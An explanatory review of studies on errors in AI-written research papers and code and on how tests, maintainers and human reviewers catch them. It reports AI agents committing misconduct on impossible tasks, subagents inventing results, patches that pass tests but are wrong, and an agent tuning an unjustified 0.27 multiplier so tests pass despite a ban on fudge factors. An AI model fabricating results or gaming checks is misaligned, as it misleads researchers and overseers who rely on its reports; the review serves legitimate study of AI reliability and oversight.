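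The choice of model affected the rate of misconduct as much as the instructions did. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in 1 of 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. A single error rate for "AI" in a given month therefore doesn't show how much models differ.

### Two questions whose answers were not yet public

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a completed paper that was not yet public. The paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

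They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about a detector that warns when the data given to a prediction model for tables have drifted from the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for specialised processors, and full access to a computer and the web. Each had six days, including a one-day extension that the researchers granted when the first drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. People intervened twice more, once to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents and once to ask for a more readable rewrite.

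The agents' engineering was sound. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

David Africa, an author of the personas study, still gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen, an author of the study on tables, gave the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. For quality, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims, Africa gave the first paper 2 out of 4 and Nguyen gave the second 1 out of 4.

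The second paper shows how a study with reproducible numbers can reach a false or unsupported conclusion. The agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, and none worked as a detector. It discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. A few failed attempts can't rule out signals that nobody has tried.

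In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Africa thought that the personality traits it tested looked hand-picked and that the results reflected choices made after the fact. He also found the writing too dense and hedged to make clear what the agent had done. These complaints mix errors with poor judgement, so the number of errors can't be inferred from the grade of 2.

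Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and found five cases in which subagents, which the main agent had started to do part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. The number of false results in a project therefore depends on whether one counts those in intermediate work or only those in the final paper. The main agent's record is encouraging, but the five cases exclude any false result that both it and the researchers missed. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Both agents had abandoned more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

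To test whether the software around the model had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running it as an agent. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. However, it found a real dataset in which the data had drifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

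Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covers only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim.

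The lack of blinding matters most for judgements of interest and originality. It matters less for the main error in the second paper, because the agent's own AI reviewer also objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general absence. The agent received this criticism before it finished, and it responded to such comments mostly by adding caveats.

A larger sample comes from FARS, the system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. It produced 166 papers in its first public run, and its developers kept them all, including weak papers and negative results. This avoids the selection that makes showcase examples useless for estimating an error rate. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 282 volunteer reviews of 140 of these papers, covering research integrity as well as quality. The reviewers judged some papers to be strong, but they repeatedly found experiments that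 were too narrow, weaknesses in method and integrity problems. Two of the named reviewers had also helped to develop FARS, so not all the reviews were independent.

### A baseline from published papers

*To Err Is Human* counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers from two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. This is the nearest figure to a human baseline, but it needs some adjustment. The checker looks for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and claims that contradict the reported results. One language model lists possible mistakes, and a second removes those it classifies as false alarms.

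To validate the checker, the researchers examined 316 of its reports, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of the planted mistakes on average.

Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper. Multiplying by 0.832 removes the false alarms, and dividing by 0.60 adds the mistakes that the checker missed:

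4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The estimate could be well off. Each of the 60 papers contained at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially substantive, so they were not typical. Planted mistakes may also differ from natural ones.

Most of the 6.5 mistakes would not change a reader's view of the paper. The checker counted a mistake as substantive if it could change some results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. It reported at least one substantive mistake in about 27% of the papers in the sample: 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. The checker's labels mostly matched those of the human judges. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as substantive and the judges labelled 86, including 62 that the checker had also labelled substantive.

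The human baseline presumably includes some recent papers whose authors used AI tools. Mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. ICLR papers from 2018, which predate these tools, averaged 4.1. This suggests that most of the baseline is unrelated to AI, but these figures aren't enough to determine what caused the increase. Longer appendices don't fully explain it, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers.

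### What can be compared

| Study | Who or what did the research | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | The AI Scientist with GPT-4o | 7 manuscripts | The researchers, with the code | 57% had wrong or invented numbers |
| Mitchener and colleagues | Kosmos, 2025 | 102 statements | Experts, without the code | 21% refuted |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven models | 231 runs on impossible tasks | The researchers, with the run record | 16% misconduct, 34% with unsound work included |
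| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 papers | Authors of the original studies | Both rejected |
| *To Err Is Human* | Mostly people, 2018–2025 | 2,500 published papers | AI checker, from the text | 27% had a potentially substantive mistake |

The 57% in the first row and the 27% in the last come from different kinds of checks. Beel and colleagues could check numbers against the code, while the AI checker had only the text, so an invented number that is consistent with the rest of a paper would count in the first row but not in the last. The human papers had also already passed peer review, and their authors had had a chance to correct them. The two figures therefore don't show that AI-generated papers are twice as likely to be seriously wrong.

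The error counts per report are not comparable either. The five wrong claims in a section of a Kosmos report are findings, whereas many of the mistakes in published papers, at 6.5 per paper, are slips in formulas or cross-references. A fair comparison would apply one definition of error to AI-generated and human papers, with the same access to the code.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) comes closer to this, although it compares scores, not errors. It describes ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents wrote papers and three kinds of reviewer assessed them: an AI reviewer that read only the manuscript, AI agents that also inspected the files, and people. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR in the manuscript-only review. The other two kinds of review showed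 that this result was too favourable. An error count based on text alone is probably too low for the same reason, and more so for AI-generated papers if agents are more likely than people to invent results.

The first section's example of 0.5 serious errors per paper looks plausible, and perhaps low, for papers that a system writes without supervision. Four of Beel and colleagues' seven manuscripts had at least one wrong or invented number, not counting errors in method, and at least one of the two papers in the shadow evaluations had an unsupported main conclusion. The estimate could easily change, because it rests on nine papers from two systems. It also doesn't apply to work in which a scientist directs the agent and checks each step.

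The available error rates don't show a trend over time, because each group used its own tasks and its own definition of an error. Crashes have still fairly clearly become less common. In early 2025, The AI Scientist could not run five of twelve experiments, even though people had given it a working program to modify. The agents in the shadow evaluations started without a working program and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Their task was harder, so the difference in tasks can't explain why they crashed less. There is no comparable evidence that unsupported conclusions have become less common.

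The few results for the newest models are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the failures in the shadow evaluation, but Gusev and Bernal Neira, who used it for some of their work, found no major error in the part they have checked. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on narrow data-analysis questions with fixed answers. The agents answer each question with different versions of the data and with no data, which helps to distinguish analysis from guessing.

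While preparing that test, the researchers found errors in the official answers. They took 193 questions about single-cell measurements from an existing benchmark. Only 22 could be settled by calculating a statistic from the supplied data, and for four of those, the data did not support the official answer. An agent that analysed the data correctly would have lost marks on those four questions.

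## Defects in AI-written code and what tests and maintainers catch

Errors in code are easier to count than errors in any other part of research, because a computer can run the code and open-source projects keep a public history of every change. To change such a project, a programmer or agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, review the request and ask for changes, reject it or merge it into the project. If a merged change is faulty, someone usually submits another to repair it, and researchers can link the repair to the original change.

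Most of this evidence concerns product code, software that other people install and use. Research code, such as a script that analyses the data from one experiment, usually has fewer tests, and often nobody knows in advance what the right answer is. Errors in research code are therefore probably caught less often than these detection rates suggest.

### Wrong patches that pass every test

A software test runs part of a program and checks whether the output matches what the programmer expects. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score coding agents on 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of an issue and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, written by the developers who fixed the issue.

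A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue concerned escape(), a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. A second function, urlize(), needed a matching change. A patch that changed only escape() passed every test, because the developers had tested only that function's output.

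*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. Its researchers wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Stronger tests can also reject good patches, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the developers' own solution, and some of the 2,184 rejections may still be incorrect.

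In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) instead produced a mathematical specification for each of the 500 issues, stating precisely what the repaired code must do for every permitted input. They used these specifications to evaluate patches by Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model than those in most studies of this kind. About a quarter of the patches that passed every test failed on at least one permitted input. Some of those inputs may be rare in practice, and no proof can guarantee that a specification matches what the person who reported the issue wanted.

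Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect and another in which 12.75% of all the patches examined were incorrect but passed. The later studies also searched for errors more thoroughly, so the increase doesn't show that newer models make more hidden errors.

Agents often write their own tests, which may reassure reviewers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents made to speed up software. For most of these changes, the tests that maintainers merged with them also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that a change broke nothing, but not that it made the software faster.

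### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to judge patches from SWE-bench Verified as they would any other contribution. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The study covered 95 issues, and the maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

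The main analysis counted a patch as successful only if it passed the automated tests and a maintainer would merge it. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of these human patches.

Maintainers who reject about a third of known-good patches will also reject some good AI patches, so METR divided the AI approval rates by the baseline of 0.68. Its headline result is that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

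Two averages in the study give a more exact figure. The share of AI patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points. Let *a* be the share that passed the tests and *m* the share that maintainers would merge, both in per cent:

a − m = 34.9

a − m / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23.

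| Patches that passed the tests | Share maintainers would merge |
|---|---|
| Human | 68% |
| AI, before adjustment | about 39% |
| AI, relative to the human baseline | about 58% |

Maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing AI patches, or about 42% after adjustment. The adjusted figure is uncertain partly because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. The true approval rate for human patches could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted approval rate in the last row of the table between about 50% and 73%.

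The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approved one bad patch in ten, only about half of the passing AI patches would be good, not 58%. METR could not measure how often they do, because it did not plant patches with known hidden errors. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found a valid patch among them for only one issue. This suggests that maintainers rarely approve patches with errors that tests also catch, but it is weak evidence about subtler errors. The sample was also small and not random.

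A rejection doesn't always mean that a maintainer found an error. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue or contains bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch causes a fault elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two are errors in the sense used here, and the third usually is not. METR shows the proportions in a chart but doesn't state the numbers. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for functional errors, but it gives no count either. Maintainers therefore catch errors that tests miss, but the share of passing patches with such errors is lower than the share they rejected.

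The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers' fussiness about details probably doesn't explain the gap between AI and human patches. METR also asked how far each patch had come towards something the maintainer could merge. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80% on this scale. When METR counted AI patches that scored more than 80% as successful, the results were very similar to the main ones.

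The study's unusual conditions could have affected the results for both groups. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches because the issues were old. The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can normally respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work, and newer models might do better. However, the quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that Ma and colleagues found to be wrong suggests that weak tests still matter.

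### CodeRabbit's count of issues

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It reports an average of 10.83 issues per AI co-authored request, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

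CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs more checking. It could not confirm who wrote each request and assumed a human did wherever it found no sign of AI. If some of the "human" requests contained AI-written code, the true difference may be larger or smaller than reported, depending on the quality of that code.

A bigger problem is that automated tooling counted the issues, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. It reports 341 critical issues per 100 AI co-authored pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. An average of more than two critical issues per human pull request suggests that the tool has a low threshold for "critical" or raises many false alarms. The ratio between the groups could still be about right if false alarms were equally common in both, but CodeRabbit's announcement gives no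 evidence that they were.

The count is also per pull request, so a group with longer pull requests would tend to have more issues. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents and found that the agents differed in the number of quality issues they introduced, but most of the differences disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed.

### Errors that surface after merging

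Researchers can find errors that maintainers missed by following merged changes and counting later repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. They searched for fixes that maintainers merged within 30 days and that touched at least one of the same files. An AI judge decided whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. A human checker agreed with 90% of a sample of the judge's positive verdicts.

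By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 agent requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human requests. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Both percentages are minimum estimates because the method misses slower repairs and repairs made in other files.

Many of these errors may have escaped because nobody looked for them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that in projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, people and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about 6% more often relative to human-written ones. The projects also differed in other ways, so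 this doesn't show how much review would have helped.

Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year, to May 2026. Overall, later edits changed or removed agent and human lines at similar rates. The reasons for the edits differed:

| Outcome | Agent code relative to human code | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change or removal | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
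| Corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Reversal of the original change | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |
| Security warnings in the code | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| High-severity security warnings | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |

After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. The estimate for reversals is too imprecise to show a difference. The security figures are counts of warnings from an automatic scanner, some of which may be false alarms.

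In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that such results depend heavily on measurement choices. They reran five published study designs, including Xia and Miller's, on 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects. Changing a single measurement choice changed the result in each case.

The finding about corrective changes depended on how the researchers identified bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues compared methods against 618 human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller had used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier scored 0.94 on 100 edits that one of them labelled, so it may have been better than keyword rules alone.

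Evidence from one company points the other way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of rising pull-request volume, found that developers submitted more bug fixes after AI-labelled pull requests, but also more new features. The excess of fixes over features was only 0.3 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The study could not check whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier request, and it calls the result suggestive.

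Of the four studies, the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues gives the best evidence on missed errors, because it checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. It suggests that agent code is later fixed modestly more often. Some of that difference might reflect how readily people and agents repair agent code, since agents submitted 69.6% of the fixes to their own requests.

None of these studies gives a detection rate, because none counted the errors that maintainers caught before merging. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose agents submit 100 patches that pass the tests, 25 of them are wrong, as in the study by Ma and colleagues, and maintainers merge all 75 correct ones. Suppose also that 4% of merged patches later need a fix, close to the rate Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents.

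| Share of surviving errors that later fixes reveal | Wrong patches merged | Maintainers' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 3 of 25 | 88% |
| One in five | about 19 of 25 | 25% |

The same rate of later fixes could result from either careful or very poor review. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither detection rate is an estimate for real projects.

### Why research code is harder to check

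Errors in research code can be harder to notice than errors in product code, because a product's users often know what it should do. If a shop's program adds up an order wrongly, a customer can check the total against the prices. If a script reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points when a correct analysis would give 1, there may be nothing to check the result against. The purpose of the study was to measure that effect, so the wrong number looks like a finding. The script may also run only once, on one dataset, leaving no later users to notice the error.

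*Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents obtained plausible numerical results while departing from the intended scientific procedure. Comparing their final numbers with a published value would not have revealed this.

Scientists also seem to use few of the checks that are standard in software companies. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each respondent described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they had judged the result.

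| Check that respondents mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Automated tests | 3% |
| Review by another person | 2% |

Other respondents inspected the output, read the code or looked at plots. Running the code would not reveal a silent error. The true share of respondents who used each check may be higher, because they wrote from memory about a single task and O'Brien and colleagues counted only explicitly mentioned checks. Respondents who described particular checks were not reliably more confident in their evaluation than those who did not. Respondents' confidence was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in their own ability.

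In some fields, researchers can test new code against an established program. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how a physicist supervised an agent over 57 sessions as it wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster. The tests compared the code's results with those of an existing program. Of the 15 issues listed in the project record, the agent resolved ten by itself with the help of the tests and two with hints from the physicist. The other three needed the physicist's judgement.

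One of those three was a made-up correction. Two of the nine outputs had differed from the reference program's by about 1 to 2%, so the agent added a multiplier to a formula and set it to 0.27, the value that minimised the worst error. All nine outputs were then within 1% of the reference, and every test passed. But 0.27 had no basis in the theory. The agent had tuned it to the same description of the universe that the tests used, and the predictions would have been wrong for any other.

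The written instructions banned "fudge factors", but the agent treated the multiplier as a legitimate free parameter. The physicist caught it in the same session by asking what the number represented, and replaced it with a correct formula that needed no tuning. This is one project, reported by the person who supervised it, so it can't show how often agents do this or how often supervisors notice. Conditions for review were also favourable, because the supervisor knew the theory and had a trusted program to compare with. For a new question, such a program may not exist, and a reviewer who sees only the paper may never learn that the code contains a multiplier.

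## What human reviewers catch in controlled tests

Experiments with planted errors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which can't be determined from the histories of open-source projects. Medical journals have run such experiments since the 1990s, so most of the evidence concerns human-written papers about clinical trials. A 2026 experiment planted errors in a paper written by an AI agent, but only eight people took part.

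### Planted errors in medical papers

In a trial that Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to its own reviewers. A few commented on four or five errors, more found one or two, and many found none. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later said that 300 reviewers had received the paper and none had spotted more than five.

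One of those reviewers replied to Smith in a letter to Times Higher Education. Unaware of the experiment, the reviewer had told the BMJ that the paper contained a number of fatal flaws, listed three of them, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. Such a review scores at most three out of eight, however many errors the reviewer noticed. An incomplete list matters little to an editor who only has to accept or reject the paper, but if the authors correct only the three listed flaws and submit to another journal, the other errors will remain.

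Baxt and colleagues published a similar test in the same year. Their 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions. The 68% figure is more worrying for AI-generated research, where unsupported conclusions are a recurring fault. A reviewer can compare a paper's conclusions with its results without the code or data.

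*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these trials, in which 607 BMJ reviewers agreed to review three test papers over several months. The papers were published trials of ways to organise clinical work, a topic that most medical reviewers could judge. The researchers disguised each one and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method.

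| Test paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites the finding that nearly a quarter of reviewers identified one error or none. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The small rise from the first paper to the third may partly reflect who stayed in the trial, since reviewers who completed all three may have been more diligent.

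Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance should decide which treatment each patient gets; otherwise, the groups may differ from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. Finding a serious error presumably leads reviewers to reject a paper, but careful reviewers may also be both stricter and more observant. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

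The trial mainly tested training. One group attended a full day of teaching, another received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the control group. They also recommended rejection more often, at 92% and 84%, compared with 76%. The trial didn't include a clean copy of each paper, so it couldn't show whether training also made reviewers object to more things that were right.

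Accounts differ on whether the benefit lasted. The original report of the trial found no apparent benefit six months after the training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of the medical evidence, gives averages of 3.25 errors caught with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from a single trial of 418 reviewers, apparently the same one, and Cochrane has low confidence in them. Even if they are right, trained reviewers still miss almost two thirds of the major errors on average.

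### Searching for contradictions

Peer reviewers may miss errors because they are also judging a paper's importance, originality and writing. In two studies, participants' only task was to look for discrepancies, meaning statements or results in the same paper that cannot both be true.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, recruited 260 readers of medical journals in person in seven countries, ranging from medical students to professors. The readers looked for discrepancies in the tables and figures of one published article. They missed 95.3% of the 39 discrepancies the researchers had identified, finding about two each on average. The sample was not random, and people recruited in person may not search for long, but these readers knew what kind of error to look for and had all the evidence in front of them.

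The second study, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, produced a much higher rate. Three scientists each read 100 trial reports, spending a median of 23 minutes per report, and a senior scientist checked their findings. A discrepancy counted only if all four agreed that nothing in the report could explain it.

| Who noticed the discrepancy | Number |
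|---|---|
| One of the three scientists | 299 |
| Two of the three | 78 |
| All three | 69 |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 |
| Total | 479 |

These counts show how much each extra reader adds. The average scientist found this many:

(299 + 2 × 78 + 3 × 69) / 3 ≈ 221

That is 46% of the total. Two of the scientists together would have found about 346 on average (two thirds of the 299, plus the 78 and the 69), or 72%. All three together found 446, or 93%.

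The true rates must be lower, because the total leaves out anything that all four people missed. This probably explains part of the gap between 46% here and 5% in the study by Cole and colleagues. The scientists were also members of a research team, whereas the 260 readers were volunteers helping someone they didn't know.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but extra reviewers help least with the errors that a single reviewer is most likely to miss. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of finding any given error, as on Schroter and colleagues' first paper, together they would find about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). But some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer finds half of the easy errors and 7% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average detection rate is still about 29%, but three reviewers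 together find only about 54% of all the errors (88% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones).

### Eight researchers and an agent-written paper

Queen and colleagues ran the 2026 experiment with DiscoveryAgent. They had audit agents write up the first five rounds of the autonomous run on protein data in the style of an academic paper, then planted errors that misrepresented what the code or the logs showed.

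A language model suggested 75 errors in three batches of 25 and rated each as easy, medium or hard to find. The researchers discarded the easy ones, which were mostly large, obvious changes. They also removed duplicates and errors that would have been almost impossible to find in the time available, such as slight changes to a number within its margin of uncertainty. A language model then inserted the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

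Queen and colleagues recruited eight people meant to represent machine-learning researchers and randomly divided them into a code group and an audit group of four each. All eight received the same paper and code and had one self-timed hour to list errors or inconsistencies as they would in a conference review. The code group could search the files for keywords but could not use AI tools. The audit group also had the research record and an audit agent, which could not change anything or rerun the analysis.

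GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each finding with the list of 36 planted errors, without information about who had made the finding or which group they were in. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific claim that had been changed. The researchers ran this comparison five times, with identical results for 53 of the 54 findings, and settled two doubtful cases by hand.

| | Code group | Audit group |
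|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found, per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors, per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues report that people working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors. But their figures also imply that the average person in the audit group still missed about 90% of the planted errors (last row). Together, the group found at most 14 of the 36, and fewer if any two people found the same error.

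The task limited detection rates because participants had to write a short explanation of each finding and give its location. They reported about five findings each in the code group and eight in the audit group. Even if every finding had matched a different planted error, the detection rates would have been only 15% and 23%. The share of findings that matched a planted error is therefore a useful second measure, and it was also much higher in the audit group.

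Luck in assigning people to groups probably doesn't explain the difference. The code group had one match in total, so its four members scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. If everyone in the audit group scored at least 2, which their average allows but does not guarantee, the four best scores were all in that group. Only one of the 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four puts the four best scorers in the audit group. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because one more match in the code group would have cut the ratio from 14 to 7.

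The design also favoured the audit group in several ways. Some planted errors contradicted the logs, which the code group did not have, so that group may have been unable to confirm them. Discarding the easy errors removed the ones that unaided readers were most likely to notice. The people who built the tool also designed the test, and participants knew whether they had the tool. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

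The audit group had both the research record and AI help, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Doing so would take two more groups, one with an AI tool but no record and one with the record but no AI. In a separate automated test by Queen and colleagues, AI auditors did much worse without the record, which suggests that the record matters. That test doesn't show what a person could do in an hour with the record alone, and reading logs by hand might well be no faster than reading code. The experiment with human reviewers also had no group with only the paper, so it can't show whether access to the code helped.

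Nobody knows how many of the unmatched findings, 20 in the code group and 19 in the audit group, were real errors. As in Litvak's test, the paper probably contained natural errors as well as planted ones. A careful reader in the code group could have spent the hour finding the natural ones and scored zero. The "valid errors" in the headline comparison are only the planted ones, so the comparison measures the detection rate for a particular set of altered claims, not how useful each review was.

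Two of the sessions show how a person and an audit agent can help each other. In one, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then worked out that the two numbers measured different quantities and withdrew the objection, which prevented a false alarm. In the other, a participant asked the agent to audit the methods. The agent found that the numerical precision stated in the paper differed from that in the code, and the participant, who would have had trouble finding this alone, reported it.

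### Why the detection rates differ so much

The detection rates in these experiments range from under 1% to about a third. The number of errors that each person found varies less.

| Test | Known errors | Found per person | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | about 3 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.6 | 29% |
| Cole and colleagues | 39 | about 2 | 5% |
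| Queen and colleagues, code group | 36 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| Queen and colleagues, audit group | 36 | 3.5 | 10% |

In all five rows, people reported fewer than four of the known errors on average, whether there were nine or 39. Some probably stopped once they had enough to reject the paper, as the BMJ reviewer did, and others ran out of time or patience. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how many errors the experimenter planted. A reviewer who finds 5% of 39 errors doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of finding the only error in an otherwise sound paper. That chance could be higher, because the reviewer has no other error to stop at, or lower, because nothing else in the paper arouses suspicion.

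It helps to split detection into steps. The reviewer needs access to evidence of the error, has to look at that evidence, and has to recognise what it means:

detection rate = share of errors with evidence available × share of those where the reviewer looks × share of those that the reviewer recognises

In a hypothetical case, the paper and code contain evidence of 80% of the errors. The reviewer looks in the right place for 5% of those and recognises half of what they see, so they detect 2% of all errors. Giving them the rest of the record would provide evidence of every error, but raise the detection rate only to 2.5%. With only the paper and code, a search tool that got the reviewer to look in the right place for 40% of the errors in evidence, instead of 5%, would raise the detection rate to 16%. This example illustrates why access to code can make so little difference by itself.

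Some errors are impossible to find without the data or the code. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a paper that reports a relative risk of 1.70 when the correct value is 1.07, so a group that is 7% more likely to fall ill appears to be 70% more likely. As with an invented table row, reviewers can catch a plausible wrong number only if it contradicts another part of the paper. The medical trials put errors of method in the manuscript itself, so their detection rates of around 30% apply to errors that a reader can see.

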